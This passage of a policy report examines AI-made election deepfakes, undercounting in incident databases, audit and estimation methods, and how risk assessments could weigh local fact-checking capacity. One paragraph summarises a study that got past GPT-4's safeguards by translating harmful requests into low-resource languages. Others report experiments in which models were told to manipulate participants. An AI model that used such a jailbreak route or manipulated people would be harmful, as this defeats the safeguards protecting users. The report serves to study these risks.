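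The regional totals suggest that the count misses many incidents in Africa and in the Americas outside the United States. Subtracting the totals for the United States, Europe, Asia and Oceania leaves only about 37 incidents for these regions since 2020. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) describes a Brazilian study that found at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images in Brazil alone between February and June 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because several videos can belong to one incident, but the study suggests that people searching in Portuguese can find many cases.

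A closer search also finds more cases in the United States. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) collected 231 deepfakes about the American election from May to December 2024, while Surfshark recorded 28 American incidents in all of 2024. Postiglione and colleagues counted individual images and clips, which explains part of the difference. They also cite research on deepfakes in a Bulgarian election, but Bulgaria is not on Surfshark's list of affected European countries.

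Other trackers seem to support Surfshark's ranking, but trackers that draw on the same news coverage will agree whether or not that coverage represents countries evenly. The German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* lists 36 deepfakes for the 2024 American election and 4 for the British one, a ratio of nine to one that almost matches Surfshark's. The detection company identifAI put the American share of all deepfake incidents, not just political ones, at 46.9 percent. Williams (2026) notes in *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents* that identifAI counted only incidents that had English-language media coverage or an explicit mention on social media.

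The same problem affects the AI Incident Database, a widely used public list. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that the database's entries come almost exclusively from English-language media. When Mengesha and colleagues did their study, 123 named volunteers had supplied 84 percent of the submissions.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Researchers who study wars have the same difficulty, but occasionally they can compare news reports with a fuller record. In *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) checked which attacks in a military file of nearly all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan had appeared in the international news. Attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to appear, so phone coverage seemed to increase violence in the news data, although it had no effect in the military data.

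No such file exists for deepfakes, but Weidmann also proposes a test that does not need one. Reporters rarely miss the most severe attacks, so a pattern that weakens as severity rises probably comes from uneven reporting. The test could be applied to Surfshark's data by comparing countries using only major incidents, such as fakes of a national leader in the last week of a campaign. If the American share were much lower among these incidents than in the full data, reporting bias would be a likely reason.

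Capture-recapture goes further and estimates how many incidents every source missed. Biologists developed it to count animals. Suppose one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 appear on both. The second list caught 12 of the first list's 40, or 30 percent. If it also caught 30 percent of all incidents, its 30 entries imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so 42 are missing from both.

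This calculation assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. According to *On the estimation of population size* (2017), lists in public health and demography often break this assumption, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there were 200 incidents, but both lists relied on local reporters who covered only 100 of them. The lists could still have 40 and 30 entries with 12 in common. The estimate would still be 100, so it would miss the 100 incidents that the reporters didn't cover.

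Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. Forgers and users crop, translate and repost fakes, so a researcher might not recognise that two entries describe the same fake. If the researcher found only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 150.

With three or more lists, statisticians can model how the lists depend on each other. In *Multiple Systems Estimation*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group describes how its researchers used 4,400 documented deaths to estimate that about 10,000 Kosovar Albanian civilians died between March and June 1999. Critics doubted that so many deaths could have gone unrecorded, but a separate survey and a decade of later record-collecting produced similar totals.

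In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) used data from international organisations, governments, charities and the media to estimate that 1,562 recorded deadly incidents were 60 to 71 percent of the true number. They also estimated that small incidents were the most likely to go unrecorded.

A similar study of deepfakes would need sources that learn about fakes in different ways, such as news reports, calls to an election office and platforms' records of user complaints. Combining existing incident databases would achieve much less, because they draw heavily on the same news coverage. Even well-chosen sources cannot reveal fakes in a community that none of them reaches.

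### Random audits

An audit avoids the problem by examining a random sample instead of waiting for reports. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) did this for six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The researchers used about 100 keywords per language to collect 3.3 million posts from October 2025 on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine. They then drew 500 posts per platform and country, so Slovakia's sample was as large as France's regardless of how many reporters each country has. Posts with more views had a proportionally higher chance of selection, and professional fact-checkers judged each post in the sample.

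About 25 percent of the TikTok sample was false or misleading, and AI had made 24 percent of that material. On YouTube the AI share was 19 percent. Both AI shares are far above the 1 percent that Bengio and colleagues reported for flagged content. The platforms and dates probably differ, but the 1 percent also excludes unflagged content, so it may miss AI-made material that nobody noticed. AI may therefore have already added more to checkers' load than the lower figure suggests.

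A high share of AI-generated content does not necessarily mean a lot of harm. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* examined 187,778 posts and found that 5.86 percent of election images were deepfakes, but most of these were benign and the harmful ones attracted little attention.

Audits like these measure what people see, not how well anyone responds. For each false post, researchers could also look for a fact-check published in the same language and record its date. This would give a direct estimate of the share of false claims that a community's fact-checkers catch. The main obstacles are access to data and trained staff. Only LinkedIn gave Science Feedback the random sample it requested, and researchers would have to train fact-checkers before auditing a language that has none. The audits would still not cover private chat groups.

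### Planted test items

Testers can also submit their own fakes and count how many the system detects. The publication Indicator posted 516 items containing AI-made images and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a later test in which Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, while LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent of the AI content.

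Planted items can expose differences between countries. In 2024 the campaign group Global Witness submitted advertisements with false election claims to TikTok and YouTube in the United Kingdom, and the platforms rejected all of them or suspended the accounts. Earlier that year, YouTube had approved every advertisement with false election claims that Global Witness and its partner Access Now submitted in India.

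Deceiving real voters to test their defences would be wrong. Researchers can test advertising review without doing so, because platforms review advertisements before publishing them. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* explains that the researchers in a 2022 American test deleted their advertisements once they had the platforms' decisions, and that a university ethics board reviewed the plan. But this method tests only advertising review. It cannot test whether residents would notice a cloned voice in a chat group, because they would have to hear it first.

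Researchers could test a newsroom or election office more safely by sending it a harmless false claim, with the manager's advance consent, and revealing the test the same day. Each test would still use scarce checking time. In the queue model, Community B has spare capacity for only one check a day, so a daily test would use all of it and the backlog would never stabilize. A test every ten days would add less than three hours to the average delay.

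Small tests also produce imprecise estimates. If a place catches 2 of 20 planted items, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. Ten recorded incidents could then mean anywhere from about 30 to 800 real ones.

### Five measures of capacity

Measuring the people and processes that do the checking is more direct. Five measures would cover the first four steps: noticing, checking, publishing and reaching the audience. The fifth step, belief, needs separate surveys or experiments.

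| Measure | Step | Existing data | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators per million posts | Noticing | Staff counts for EU languages; few counts of posts | Platforms | Moderators may not enforce the relevant rule |
| Local reporters per 100,000 people | Noticing and checking | US estimates; counts of outlets in Brazil | Journalism groups and universities | Reporters may cover only sport, or serve a county from outside |
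| Detector error by language | Checking | Laboratory tests; partial figures from platforms | Researchers, vendors and platforms | Newsrooms receive noisier files than laboratories use |
| Median time to correction | Publishing | Dates of fact-checks and of notes on X | Fact-checkers and X | It leaves out claims that nobody corrects |
| Share of the audience reached | Reaching | View counts; occasional surveys | Platforms, broadcasters and pollsters | One person can account for several views |

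Time to correction needs the most careful definition. Suppose one place corrects 10 of 100 false claims, all within three hours. Another corrects 80 of 100, 70 of them within a day, with a median of eight hours. The first place looks faster if we compare the median times of published corrections. But the share of all false claims corrected within a day is 10 percent in the first place and 70 percent in the second, and that share is much closer to what a voter would care about. Calculating it requires knowing how many false claims there were, so it depends on a random audit.

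A useful test of detectors would report missed fakes and false alarms separately for each language, at the threshold newsrooms use and on the kinds of files people send them. Developers have little commercial reason to collect such files for small languages, so a public funder would probably have to pay for them.

Platforms could measure the audience for a correction better than anyone else, because they know which accounts saw the original post. But outsiders should check the platforms' figures. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. X took a median of 30.9 days to send its moderation decisions to the EU's public database, which is too slow for monitoring an election campaign as it happens.

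When a voice message spreads through several private apps and by word of mouth, no platform could determine who heard the denial. A survey could estimate the share of listeners who did, but if a tenth of the population heard the message, a sample of 1,000 would include only about 100 listeners. The estimate would therefore have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Should one index combine them?

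A single score would be convenient for a developer or donor comparing 50 countries. The usual way to build one is to average the parts, which works badly for a process that fails at its weakest step. Take two communities and the chance of success at each of the four steps:

| Community | Notice | Check | Publish | Reach | Average | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 70% | 7% |
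| D | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 13% |

C has the better average, but D gets a correction to its audience almost twice as often. C's average would also rise by the same amount whether it improved its checking or its reach by 10 points, even though better checking would raise its overall success only from 7 to 8 percent, while better reach would double it.

Multiplying the steps or using the lowest one avoids that mistake but creates others. Reporters per head and moderators per million posts are not probabilities, and nobody knows how to convert them into the chance that someone notices a fake. A community may also have more than one way to correct a false claim. If C's election office can independently correct half of false claims about voting, C corrects about 54 percent of them overall, although its newsrooms still fail at the last step.

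Trujillo and colleagues scored the timeliness, consistency, completeness and formatting of platforms' transparency data separately, partly because the importance of each depends on what the user wants to know. Separate scores are better for verification capacity too. A donor could use five separate measures to tell whether a region needs a radio partner or a better detector, which a single score would not show.

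If a risk calculation needs one number, researchers could measure the outcome directly. They would follow a random sample of false claims and record what share of each claim's audience saw a correction in time to matter. This method requires no weights and counts every route to a correction, but it would be expensive and would cover few claims in any one place.

Publishing any of these results for small areas would also show attackers where their fakes are least likely to be corrected. Researchers could publish national figures and give the local details only to the newsrooms, election offices and funders that can act on them.

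## How much weight the variable should get

A donor who had all five measures for every community would still have to decide how much weight to give them. One donor might want to prevent as much harm as possible in total, another to protect the community with the weakest defences, and a third to offset only the harm that AI has added. Given the same figures, they could put the next fact-checker in different places. Some researchers think false content changes few minds, so they would advise all three donors to spend the money on something else.

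### Scaling risk by local capacity

The most direct approach treats verification capacity as a multiplier, so the same voice cloner gets a higher risk rating for a region with no newsroom than for a country with several. Disaster planners think similarly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, describes risk as a combination of a hazard, the people and property in its path, and their vulnerability, which includes a lack of capacity to cope.

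In AI policy, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues come close to this position in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that restrictions on who can build or use a dangerous capability work less well as it gets cheaper and spreads, so reducing harm depends more on how well a society can avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses such as election manipulation. If they are right, an assessment that ignores local defences leaves out the part of the risk that governments can still change.

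Nobody knows the right multiplier for weak verification capacity, and an invented one would make a risk rating look more precise than it is. A higher rating might also lead a company to withdraw its products from places where verification is weak. Schoolteachers there would lose access to a chatbot, while forgers could carry on with open models. Assessors could avoid false precision by using coarse categories, such as whether any newsroom or election office publishes corrections in the local language. To avoid giving companies a reason to withdraw, a regulator could tie the rating to extra safeguards and support instead of to market access.

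### Protecting the least protected group

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. Some regulators follow a milder version of this idea. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency sets its main air quality limits to protect sensitive groups, such as children with asthma, rather than the average adult. The agency cannot use the cost of meeting these limits as a reason to weaken them.

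A practical argument also supports applying this rule to AI models. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent in English. Anyone with translation software could do the same, so a weakness in Zulu put English speakers at risk too. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the argument applies to any model whose safeguards differ between languages.

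It applies less well to checkers. The lack of a newspaper in a distant region doesn't make people in London easier to fool, unless a story spreads from there. The case for protecting such a region first therefore rests mostly on fairness.

A strict version of the rule would also sacrifice large benefits. A smaller and worse-defended group always exists, and a developer who waited until a language with 300 speakers had its own fact-checkers would never release a voice cloner. People who have lost their voices to illness would be among those who went without it. Air quality rules avoid this problem by protecting sensitive groups without guaranteeing the safety of the single most sensitive person. A developer could similarly set a minimum standard, for example by offering voice cloning only in languages where it has someone to handle complaints.

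### Counting only what AI adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that assessors should count only the risk that downloadable models add, after establishing how serious the threat was before anyone could download capable models and what defences already existed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) similarly advises comparing a model with a base case to separate minimal from substantial increases in risk.

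Comparing against a baseline is the fairest way to assign responsibility to a developer. The region lacked a newsroom long before voice cloning existed, and withholding a model will not create one. Without a baseline, an assessor could blame every new technology for the same gap.

But this rule often leaves the comparison between communities unchanged. In the earlier example of a forger with AI, the weaker community's risk is 2.7 times the stronger one's whether we count all the risk or only the part that AI added.

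The two approaches diverge where deception already works well without AI. If local forgers fool nearly everyone in a district with crude impersonations, AI can add little, so the district gets a low priority even though its problem is the worst. That ranking is sensible for judging a model but a poor guide for a donor who wants to help. Kapoor and colleagues also ask how easily people can defend against the added risk, which an assessor can't answer without knowing who those people are.

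### One more check a day

Suppose that, after the 40 percent rise in load, a donor can pay for one more check a day in either of the two communities from the queue model. Community A has 10 million people and community B has 1 million, and each claim could in principle reach everyone. An exposure is one person hearing one false claim before its correction.

| Effect of one more check a day | A | B |
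|---|---|---|
| Fewer people reached before correction, per false claim | 190,000 | 235,000 |
| Fewer exposures a day, in total | 2.1 million | 0.66 million |
| Fewer exposures a day, per resident | 0.21 | 0.66 |

The extra check cuts the share of people reached by 2 percentage points in A, from 24 to 22 percent, and by 23 points in B, from 93 to 70 percent. It therefore protects slightly more people from a single claim in B, even though B has a tenth as many people. It prevents much more harm in total in A, because A receives four times as many claims. A donor who wants to minimise total harm should choose A, and one who wants to give each person the most protection should choose B.

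For the donor who wants to help the least protected group, the choice between A and B depends on whether we count delays or uncorrected claims. B is much slower to correct claims, but the average resident of A hears slightly more uncorrected claims a day, 2.7 compared with 2.6, because A receives so many.

Even if we count only the harm from AI, it is still unclear whether the extra check would help more in A or in B. If AI caused the whole rise in load, it added about 11.8 million exposures a day in A and 1.1 million in B. The extra check would remove more of these added exposures in A, but a larger share of them in B (58 percent, compared with 18 percent in A).

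These results depend on treating all exposures as equally harmful. If an exposure in B did more than 3.2 times as much damage as one in A, total harm would also be greater in B. This could easily be true for a claim that closes B's only clinic for a week. The single-claim comparison is also the most relevant one two days before a vote, when the donor is worried about one message.

The cost of a check can matter more than the choice of rule. If a check takes nearly seven times as much work in B as in A, the money for one check in B buys 6.7 in A. Those checks would spare about 875,000 people per claim in A, and A would come out ahead in every row of the table. A donor might then do better to make checking in B cheaper, for example by paying the distant office to put its records online.

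### The case for little weight

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. In their view, most people see little misinformation, and those who see a lot usually go looking for it. They can already find more than they have time to read, so a larger supply changes little. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half the cases involved no intent to deceive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. If demand is the main problem, more fact-checkers will not solve it, because people who want a story to be true will ignore them.

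Research on political campaigns supports the idea that minds are hard to change. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections.

Many AI fakes also seem to do little harm. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* assessed 112 items that Full Fact had checked and found that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm. In 24 of these cases too few people believed the claim, in 19 the topic was trivial, and in 17 the claim was only narrowly inaccurate. In the other six, the people who believed it lacked the means or motivation to act on it. But Full Fact chose which claims to check, so the proportions do not describe everything that circulates. AI's role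 was also certain in only 33 cases. The claims circulated in a country with national newspapers, broadcasters and professional fact-checkers, so some of the disbelief may have resulted from good verification.

Research on vaccine posts suggests that better fact-checking may miss much of the content that influences people. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024), by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand, estimates how Facebook posts affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered willingness by about 0.05 percentage points. Unflagged sceptical posts, including accurate news stories about rare deaths after vaccination, lowered it by about 2.3 points. Fact-checkers can add context to an accurate story, but they cannot call it false. But Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer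 people, so their small effect may partly reflect the fact-checkers' success.

Conversations with AI are more persuasive than most campaign material. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a study of nearly 77,000 people, found that chatting with a model could shift political opinions by around 12 percentage points. Models that made more factual claims persuaded more people, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), models arguing for a candidate moved that candidate's opponents by up to about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the United States, and by about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

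These experiments show that AI can change minds, but they don't refute the case against worrying about fakes. Participants had agreed to take part in a discussion, while someone who receives a forwarded clip can delete it after five seconds.

The argument from demand is weakest for plain practical facts. Few voters want their polling station to be closed, so the voice message only has to sound plausible until the polls close, without satisfying or overcoming any political preference. A correction should work well against such a claim if it reaches voters, so verification capacity is important in this case. Verification capacity deserves less weight for a story that flatters a party's supporters, because they have a reason to reject the correction.

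Most of the sceptics' evidence also comes from places with many checkers. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024) that exposure to false content is generally low and concentrated among people who seek it out. They add that harms may be more severe outside the United States and Western Europe, where there is little research. The set of 78 deepfakes has a similar limitation, because it could not include fakes that nobody reported.

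### Susceptibility in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments that provide some evidence on whether people in different countries respond to persuasion in the same way. They compared one-sided information cards with two versions of a language model. They gave one version only a goal and told it not to deceive or invent facts. They told the other to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table shows how many people who initially disagreed with the cards or model switched sides.

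| Topic | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance, the model that was told not to deceive influenced people almost as much as the manipulative one. A fact-checker who read its messages might have found nothing false. Even perfect verification would therefore leave people with some susceptibility to AI.

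Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more likely to act on the policy and health topics, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, but fewer became more convinced of a view they already leaned towards. British and American participants differed significantly in only 5 of 12 comparisons. Where they differed, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

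Indian participants would therefore look less susceptible on those topics if ranked by belief, but more susceptible if ranked by action. For a false message about polling stations, the relevant outcome is whether people stay at home.

These comparisons do not show whether AI is more or less persuasive in India. They pool people who talked to the model with people who only read cards, and the researchers calculated the size of the AI's effect only for all three countries together. The tasks also differed. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, for instance, while British participants considered facial recognition by the police. Indians could donate up to 180 rupees (about $2), and Americans up to $3. Participants came from online work platforms, so they do not represent their countries.

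It would still be unwise to assume that test results from one country apply to another. Lin and colleagues found much larger effects in Canada and Poland than in the United States, which supports this caution, although the elections also differed. Google used earlier results from this line of work in its safety report on the Gemini 3 Pro model. A developer with a limited budget could learn more by testing in one additional country with a very different media system than by using a larger American sample.

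The experiments left out checking by outsiders. In the policy experiments, participants could not leave the browser window, because the researchers had invented the charities and did not want anyone to look them up. A better test would let some participants search the web or see a correction from a local outlet a few hours later. Researchers could then measure how much of the AI's effect remains after checking in each country.

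Differences in susceptibility would have to be large to cancel out the gap between A and B. After the rise in load, a claim reaches 93 percent of B's people before correction and 24 percent of A's. If people who believe the claim are equally likely to act on it in both groups, B's people would have to be about a quarter as likely as A's to believe it for the damage per head to be equal.

### When a local failure could become catastrophic

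*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe. A failure confined to B could not meet the first threshold, because only a million people live there. The harm would have to spread beyond B, and the evidence differs for each way it might spread.

Communal violence has the clearest link to propaganda. David Yanagizawa-Drott's *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014) compared Rwandan villages that could receive a hate radio station during the 1994 genocide with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about 10 percent of participation in the violence to the broadcasts. This is strong evidence that media can add to mass killing. It is weak evidence that fact-checkers could prevent it, because the station called for murder with the support of people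 in power, and a reporter who contradicted it would have been in danger.

A country that is good at checking claims can still fail to stop a riot. After a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, social media users spread a false name for the attacker and said he was an asylum seeker. Police said the next day that the name was wrong, but rioting began that evening and continued in other towns for about a week. The correction was fast by the standards of any community in this comparison, but it could not remove the hostility to immigrants that made the rumour attractive.

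A false report could also set off a crisis between states. In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister reacted to a fake article about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the exchange went no further. In May 2017, hackers put false quotes from Qatar's emir on the website of the state news agency. Qatar denied the quotes within hours, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them, and in June both governments joined a blockade of Qatar that lasted more than three years. Both governments had older grievances against Qatar and did not need to believe the quotes. These cases suggest that a quick denial can clear up a misunderstanding between governments, but has little effect on a government that wants a pretext.

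The best evidence that local verification matters comes from epidemics. In 2003, political and religious leaders in northern Nigeria told parents to refuse the polio vaccine, claiming that it contained substances that caused infertility or HIV. Kano state stopped vaccinating for almost a year, and the virus spread from Nigeria to about 20 countries. The response cost more than $500 million. Assurances from the World Health Organization and the national government did not end the boycott. Many people distrusted foreign medicine after a drug company's 1996 trial in Kano, during which children died. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004, after its own representatives took part in testing the vaccine and it obtained a supply from Indonesia, which is also mainly Muslim.

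Checking helped in Kano because people there trusted the checkers, and because an epidemic moves slowly enough that a check can still matter months later. The damage was still far below Saeri and colleagues' threshold. A more contagious and deadly disease could exceed it, but no outbreak on record has become a catastrophe mainly because one community lacked fact-checkers.

None of these cases involved AI in a major way, so they are evidence about the later steps of the path and not about uplift. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 uncorrected dangerous claims starts serious local violence, and that 1 in 100 of those outbreaks grows into a catastrophe. In the four-step example, the chance that no correction gets through was 93 percent when one step was weak and 34 percent when all four were strong. The chance of catastrophe per dangerous claim is then about 9 in a million with the weak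 step and 3 in a million without it. Strengthening that step would prevent nearly two-thirds of the risk, if corrections stop violence at all. But the 1-in-1,000 and 1-in-100 figures are invented, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so nobody can yet estimate whether the risk is worth much attention.

### Vulnerability in expert surveys and official frameworks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw the others' ratings and reasons and could revise their own, a procedure known as the Delphi method. Assuming no new safeguards, the specialists gave an average probability of 12.8 percent that false information spread inadvertently by AI systems would cause a catastrophe by 2030. Deliberate disinformation was a separate category, which 22 percent of the panel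 named among their top three concerns.

The 12.8 percent figure is weak evidence for the local paths to catastrophe described above, because many ordinary frauds and mistakes can add up to more than $100 billion in losses without any single crisis. One participant defended a high rating by citing the worldwide cost of scams, but gave the threshold as $20 billion instead of the study's $100 billion. Another thought that people already believe so many false things that the extra harm "has a ceiling". The participants were also specialists in the risks they rated, and such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do.

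The study does cover who is vulnerable, but it divides people by role and industry. Its panel rated AI users and members of the public as the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security among the most vulnerable sectors. The schoolteacher and a listener in the well-served country would both count as affected members of the public. The study's definition of vulnerability covers how exposed people are and how badly they would be hurt but, unlike the climate panel's, does not mention their capacity to cope. Of the 211 participants whose region appears in the results, 79 percent were from Europe or North America, two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean. This panel would have had trouble rating local differences even if the survey had asked about them.

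Company frameworks mostly count what AI adds, as Google's manipulation threshold does. OpenAI now gives the subject even less weight. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk, but the April 2025 revision stopped tracking it and left the problem to usage policies and investigations of misuse. That is defensible if persuasion rarely causes catastrophes, but investigators will find less misuse in places where nobody reports it.

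The EU's code of practice comes closer to minimising total harm, because it focuses on manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. By that standard, A matters more than B almost automatically. The EU's AI Act, the law behind the code, also protects weaker groups regardless of their size. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act's introduction gives ethnic and religious minorities as examples of vulnerable groups. A court might apply the ban to a system that targets speakers of a minority language, but the ban does not require anyone to find out where checkers are missing.

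The 2026 International AI Safety Report notes that suitable defences vary with geography, language and socioeconomic conditions. Its list of ways to recover from harm caused by synthetic media includes systems for correcting false content and notifying the public. It offers no method for comparing communities or deciding which to help first.

Raman and colleagues propose a scheme that could take local capacity into account with little change. They judge misinformation from AI models by how severe its effects are, whether they can be reversed, and how far and fast it spreads. They would regard false vaccine advice in a pandemic as an intolerable risk, while bad advice about house plants would fall far below that threshold. They vary the threshold by subject and not by place, but reversibility and spread both depend on who can issue a correction. The effects of false vaccine advice are easier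 to reverse in a town where the clinic's nurse speaks on the radio every morning than in one where the nurse hears about the advice a month later.
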